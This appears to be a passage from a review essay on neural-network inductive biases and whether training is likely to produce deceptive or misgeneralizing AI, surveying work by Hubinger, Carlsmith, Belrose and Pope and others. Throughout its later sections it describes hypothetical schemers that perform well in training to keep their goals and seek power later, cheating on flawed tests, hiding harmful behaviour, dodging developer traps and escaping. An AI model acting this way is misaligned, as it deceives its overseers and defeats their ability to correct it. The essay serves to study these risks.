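What networks favor also depends on their architecture. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers, the design behind most language models, with plain fully connected networks on parity, the task of deciding whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers handled noise better but performed poorly on parities over long strings, even with plenty of data. Fully connected networks kept improving on these as the data grew. Paren interprets this as a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not account for the whole difference.

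In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed a transformer's inductive bias. They replaced the fixed curves that the transformer applies to its internal values with curves fitted to one task, froze them, and retrained the network from scratch. On tasks such as adding four-digit numbers, training took between a third and half as long. But curves fitted to one of these tasks rarely helped with another, and many did worse than the standard ones. On ordinary text and code, the gains were small, though they carried over better between datasets. The standard transformer's bias seems to suit language much better than arithmetic.

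SGD can favor some parameter settings over others even when they compute exactly the same function. In the smallest example in *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a network multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b, and is trained to return the input unchanged. Any pair with a × b = 1 does this, but SGD drifts until both numbers are 1 or both are −1. This happens because noise in the training labels keeps pushing the parameters around, and they settle where the pushes are weakest. The average squared size of a push is 4(a² + b²), which is 17 when a is 2 and b is 1/2, but only 8 when both are 1. When the researchers wrote each weight in a larger version of the network as a product of two others, SGD settled on a different solution, although the network could still compute the same functions.

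This preference does not change the network's answers, but it shows that SGD does not simply draw at random from all the parameter settings that fit the data.

### Does simplicity explain good generalization?

Many of these researchers argue that networks generalize well because they favor simple functions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, see a gap in this explanation. Classical learning theory does connect simplicity to generalization, but the whole class of models has to be simple. If a learner can choose only from a class with limited flexibility, a model's error on the training examples is probably close to its error on new ones, given enough data. This theorem holds whatever process produced the data.

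The theorem doesn't help with modern networks because they are flexible enough to fit even random labels. Newer explanations therefore rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, measured, for example, by the length of its description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this property to good generalization. In their view, calling it "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

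In the Boolean experiments, the strongly biased network did well on simple targets and badly on complex ones, so its bias helped only when the target was also simple. Goldblum and colleagues' compression results are evidence that many real datasets have simple patterns. But these results come from datasets people have tested, so they give less reason to expect simplicity in rules that may be complicated, such as what a person would want in an unfamiliar situation.

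### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how a Bayesian learner trades accuracy against complexity. Its measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Any solution sits in a region of parameter settings with nearly the same loss, meaning error on the training data. The LLC measures how fast this region shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. A solution in a broad basin has a low LLC and counts as simple.

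Given n training examples, the theory assigns each solution a "free energy" of approximately

n × loss + LLC × log n

where log is the natural logarithm. The learner puts most of its weight on the region with the lowest free energy. The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy wins in the end, but a simpler solution can stay ahead for a long time.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's, but an LLC that is 40 higher. With 10,000 examples, B's lower loss reduces its free energy by 100 relative to A's, but its higher LLC adds about 368, so the learner favors A. With 100,000 examples, the reduction is 1,000 and the addition is about 461, so the learner favors B. The switch happens at about 43,000 examples, and it can be abrupt because the weight on each solution depends exponentially on its free energy.

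Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labeled examples. Regret, the amount by which the expected reward falls short of the best possible, replaces loss. They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In about 40% of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse earned a larger reward for reaching the cheese sooner.

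The mouse's behavior went through three stages, with fairly sudden changes between them:

| Stage | Behavior | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The means come from 25 training runs. At each change, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. Late in the third stage the LLC drifted down while the behavior stayed the same, which suggests the network was finding a simpler way to produce that behavior. However, the researchers had chosen the training settings that most often produced two clear changes. Under some other settings, the mouse skipped the second stage.

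The main weakness of this approach is that its theorems cover Bayesian learning, while the mouse's network learned by gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between the two an open problem. Their experiment shows that the theory can predict the pattern of training in a small case, but it doesn't show that networks train this way for the reason the theory gives.

Proponents hope to use the theory to control what models learn. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note that most current alignment methods work by choosing training data, although nobody understands well how data shape a model's internal workings. They argue that tests alone can't show how a model will behave in new situations, and they want mathematical tools for detecting which structures a model has formed and for choosing data that produce the right ones. They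 also worry, based on the free-energy formula, that if the intended behavior is complicated and a slightly less accurate shortcut is simple, training might settle on the shortcut even when the data specify the intended behavior perfectly.

### Grokking

A network's solution can also change long after it has fitted its training data. In 2022 Power and colleagues described "grokking", in which a network first gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then gets the new ones right too after much more training.

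*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes this to competition between two circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out a computation. One memorizes the training examples, and the other applies the general rule. The memorizing circuit forms faster, so the network fits the training data early. But developers often train with weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters toward zero, which favors the circuit that can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters. If that is the general circuit, it gradually replaces the memorizing one.

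Which circuit training favors depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit needs larger parameters for each additional example it stores, while the parameters for the general rule stay about the same size. Suppose memorizing takes 1 unit of parameter size per example and the general rule takes 500 units in total. Memorizing then needs smaller parameters below 500 examples, and the rule needs smaller ones above. The paper calls this threshold the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits alike, so the theory predicts that it can change how long grokking takes but not the threshold.

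The theory also predicts "ungrokking". If a network has learned the general rule and developers continue training it on a dataset below the critical size, it should go back to memorizing and start failing on new examples. For datasets near the critical size, the theory predicts "semi-grokking", in which the late improvement is only partial.

Networks sometimes generalize first and memorize later. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a low LLC, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. This order is the reverse of grokking, but it fits the free-energy picture, in which a learner can give up simplicity for a lower loss as training continues.

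## Does this bias make deceptive or misgeneralizing models likely?

Two networks can get the same score on every test their developers have and still behave differently in new situations. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification. Inductive bias determines which of these networks training tends to produce, and this matters most for safety when the networks pursue different goals.

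### Learning the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. The best-known example, from Langosco and colleagues (2022), uses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right.

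*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent the problem. The paper proves two theorems about what happens when the levels that distinguish the two goals are rarer than that.

The first theorem concerns the usual training objective, the highest average reward over the training levels. Real training stops a little short of the best possible average. If the goals conflict in a smaller share of levels than that shortfall, a model can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as well trained. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the goals conflict in one training level in a thousand, and training stops within 0.01 of the best average. Pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, which is within the tolerance. If the goals conflict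 in 90% of levels after deployment, and the model loses more than half a point each time, the average loss is more than 0.45. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that the inductive bias makes it likely.

The second theorem is about an objective called minimax regret. An adversary looks for the levels where the model falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and training aims to minimize that shortfall. A model that ignores the coin would soon face many levels with the coin in odd places. If training gets within 0.01 of the best result on this objective, the model's average reward is within 0.01 of the best for any mix of levels, including one in which the goals always conflict.

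Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives on three maze games with a simulated mouse. In one game, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. In another, it could learn to go to a dish that usually held the cheese. The third rewarded opening chests, and the mouse could learn to collect more keys than it needed. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless the two goals conflicted in about 10% of levels. In the dish game, conflicts in 1% of levels were enough to prevent this.

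All the adversarial methods succeeded in the corner game when the goals conflicted in 1% of levels, and the strongest one worked in every game even when the goals conflicted in only one level in 100,000. However, the strongest method calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside simple games. When it had to estimate that reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The approach also depends on developers being able to create situations in which the goals conflict, and rewarding the right behavior there.

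More varied training would not help in the same way against scheming. The CoinRun agent ignored the coin when it was moved from its usual place, so it missed the reward. A schemer would collect the coin wherever it was during training, because it performs well on purpose.

### Three models that fit the training equally well

A model can itself be an optimizer, meaning that it searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues argued that a bias toward simplicity favors optimizers, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. A penalty on running time works against these models, because searching takes time.

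Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, applied this kind of reasoning to deception. He assumed training so varied and demanding that only a model that fully understands its designers' aim can do well. He described three kinds of model that would do equally well, using an analogy in which God wants people to follow the Bible:

| Kind of model | Why it performs well in training | Analogy |
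|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Its own goal is the designers' goal | Jesus Christ, who has the same values as God |
| Corrigibly aligned | It aims to find out what the designers want and do it | Martin Luther, who studies the Bible to learn what it asks |
| Deceptively aligned | It has a different long-term goal, which good performance serves | Blaise Pascal, who obeys to stay out of hell |

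The kind of model that results may depend on the order of events during training, so Hubinger made the comparison twice, once assuming high path dependence and once assuming low.

Under high path dependence, the model starts with rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as a faulty detector of gold coins. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect these before it learned how its training works. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a complex goal, because most early gains in performance come from learning about the world. By the time the model understands its training, it knows more about what the designers want than its goals reflect.

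SGD could then replace the faulty goals with a pointer to this knowledge, which would make the model corrigibly aligned. But a pointer can be slightly wrong, like a duckling's rule that its mother is the first thing it sees, and correcting it might take many steps. Hubinger thinks it would be shorter to extend the existing goals into the future, from collecting gold coins in this episode to collecting them forever. The model would then have a reason to do whatever the designers want, because it can collect more coins later if it gets through training unchanged. After that, its goal no longer affects its performance, so SGD stops correcting the goal.

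Robert Kirk, in a comment on Hubinger's talk, doubted that this change is so small, because a model must be able to plan far ahead before a long-term goal can guide it. If the model already represents the training objective accurately, making that objective its goal could be just as easy. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, adds that early training has already moved the model close to the intended goal. An agent that has learned to collect round gold things needs only a small correction to collect gold coins. He still worries that so many goals could motivate scheming that one of them might be closer than the intended goal.

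Under low path dependence, only the properties of the finished model matter, and Hubinger compares the three kinds of model on simplicity and speed. He assumes they all need the same knowledge of the world and the same search procedure, so any difference in description length comes from their goals. The internally aligned model must store the designers' entire goal, and the corrigibly aligned one needs an accurate pointer to it. The deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one, so it is the simplest of the three, but its extra reasoning makes it slower.

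Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more because he thinks real-world data follow simple patterns, which aren't necessarily fast to compute. He therefore concludes that training favors deception under both assumptions. In the discussion, he gave about a 90% chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce deceptive models if developers kept scaling it up, and about a 70% chance for language modeling alone. He asked readers not to take these numbers too seriously, and he began the analysis in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* by admitting that "we don't understand machine learning (ML) inductive biases very well".

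### The counting argument

Part of Hubinger's case is that there are many more possible Pascals than Luthers or Christs. Carlsmith sets this out as a "strict" counting argument:

1. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If the reward is for gold coins, it has to value gold coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can value paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else over the long term, provided that performing well in training is a good way to gain power later.
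3. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not accept the last step as it stands, because SGD may favor one class of models over the other. Similarly, if a neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't say much about where Bob ate unless we know which food he likes. Training can also overcome a very large difference in numbers. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, and that one step of gradient descent could rule out half of the remaining goals. A hundred steps would then cancel the advantage, and a large training run may take more than a million. Carlsmith made up the ratio, but the example shows that schemer-like goals can vastly outnumber the others without making a schemer the likely result of training.

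He gives more weight to what he calls the "hazy" version. On this version, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. He describes this argument as "unprincipled and informal". He estimated the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

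Both versions depend on step 2. Scheming only helps the model if good performance protects its goal, and SGD might keep changing that goal anyway. Even if the goal survived, the model might never get an opportunity worth waiting for.

### How much simpler is a schemer?

A schemer can have a very simple goal, which could be an advantage if SGD favors simplicity. Carlsmith tried to estimate the size of this advantage for a model with a trillion parameters. He supposed that the model uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as "honesty" and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, or one millionth of the model.

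Even this overstates the advantage. A schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate it, so it saves only the information needed to connect that concept to its goals. If the model had 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label could pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer would save about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

Scheming's disadvantage in speed looks larger in the same rough terms. If a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence, a schemer that spends ten of them working out why it should perform well uses 0.1% of its computation, a thousand times the 0.0001% of parameters in the first estimate. The schemer also has to check whether to act yet, which is harder if its developers set traps that look like real opportunities. Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage in speed probably outweighs the advantage in simplicity.

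This comparison assumes that a percentage of the parameters matters about as much as the same percentage of the computation, which nobody has shown. A model might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or keep the conclusion in memory instead of deriving it again. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and thinks the differences in parameters and computation may both be too small to matter.

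He also doubts what a strong simplicity bias would predict about a schemer's goal. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce a model with that goal, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Goals that are prominent in training might be simpler for the model to adopt, but that would make the intended goal simpler to adopt too.

### Does the argument prove too much?

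Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to other problems, yet the network generalized.

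Networks can fit their training data and still fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such networks by rewarding them during training for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks classified almost all the training data correctly but did little better than chance on new data, while an ordinarily trained network got 98.5% right. The bad networks were often close to the good ones in parameter space, but SGD still avoided them.

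Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a 50% chance. They argue that counting goals has the same weakness, and that the hazy version of the argument only makes the list of possibilities vaguer. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

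They also argue that a network learns many habits that apply in particular situations, and that its "goal" is a summary of its behavior rather than a separate component that directs a search. Even a system that searches explicitly, they argue, need not pursue its objective in any broad sense. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that searching harder would produce plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than plots to blackmail the hospital. They accept that their view leaves open which habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

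Hubinger answered that one should count algorithms, or the parameter settings that implement them, rather than functions. Simple functions correspond to more parameter settings, as random draws from untrained networks also suggest, so this count predicts that networks generalize. The overfitting example therefore refutes a uniform count over functions but not a count weighted by the network's real bias. Hubinger thinks a weighted count would still favor deceptive models.

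Belrose replied that SGD adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed. Because it does not search over programs or circuits of varying lengths, Belrose argued, results about Solomonoff's prior or speed priors do not apply. Hubinger said the analysis could easily be limited to algorithms of a fixed size. He also agreed that there had been little good formal work on the question, and said he was now more hopeful about experiments.

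The experiments on Boolean functions found that a network of fixed size can still favor simple functions. Neither side has measured how much of the parameter space produces schemers, compared with honest models that perform equally well.

Good generalization is also weaker evidence against scheming than it appears, because a schemer would get new test questions right too. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader pointed out that CoinRun agents trained on levels with the coin moved learned the intended rule, even though countless strange rules also fit those levels. Another reader replied that these agents were far too simple to scheme, and that in a model capable of scheming, almost any long-term goal would fit all the training data, so examples like the moved coin could not correct it. This reply explains why good generalization does not settle the question, but it does not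 show that SGD would find such a goal.

Belrose and Pope also offer evidence that the bias works against scheming. Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. However, a sign that looks subtle to a person might make a large difference to a network's internal state.

### Reward and pretraining

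Hubinger's comparison assumes that honest and deceptive models earn equal reward. But developers' rewards are often flawed, and the intended model may then earn less. If some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, a model that cheats to pass them scores higher than one that writes correct code.

More recent work on "behavioral selection" starts from this point. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever parts of a model led to rewarded actions, so one can ask which motivations would lead a model to take those actions. At least three could earn the highest reward:

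- **Reward-seeking.** The model wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- **Scheming.** The model wants something later on and performs well so that it will still have influence then.
- **A mixture of narrower drives.** The model might want to pass tests in coding tasks and to please the user in conversation, for example.

Simplicity, speed, the number of possible goals and what the model learned before reinforcement learning then act as a prior over these motivations. The number of possible goals favors scheming, and simplicity favors either of the two general motivations over a long list of separate, narrow drives. Speed favors the narrow drives, because they need the least reasoning. The prior also matters because training stops well before it finds the behavior with the highest reward, so a model may never learn to cheat on a test because it never tried to during training.

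Suppose that in 1% of its attempts, a model thinks about how its work will be graded, and that it earns a reward of 0.8 on those attempts and 0.5 on the rest. Reinforcement learning will make such thinking more common. But if the model learns the task itself quickly, the other attempts may start to earn just as much while thinking about the grader is still rare. Training on many different tasks could change the result, because thinking about the grader may help with all of them, while a trick for one task may be useless on the others.

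Slow reasoning can be counted twice in this approach. If it lowers the reward, selection already penalizes it, so the prior should include only any additional effect. As in Carlsmith's argument, the number of possible goals is weak evidence unless someone connects it to the bias of real networks. The approach also mostly leaves out path dependence and changes in a model's motivations after deployment, when it may reflect on its goals or share memories with other copies. Developers' tests are a further complication because they may remove reward-seekers, which can be exposed when a test offers reward for harmful behavior, while a competent schemer would behave well in order to be deployed.

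Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence that pretraining shapes the bias of language models. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write code with security flaws and not tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

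The training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act like someone who wants to do harm". The model partly learned the broad rule. A plausible explanation is that pretraining on human text had already linked secretly sabotaging someone's code with other kinds of malice, so a small change to the model was enough to produce all of them. This kind of bias depends on the pretraining data, and counting possible goals would not reveal it.

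Emergent misalignment is not evidence of scheming, because the model openly gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. A schemer would have had good reason to answer those questions well and hide its bad behavior to gain power later.
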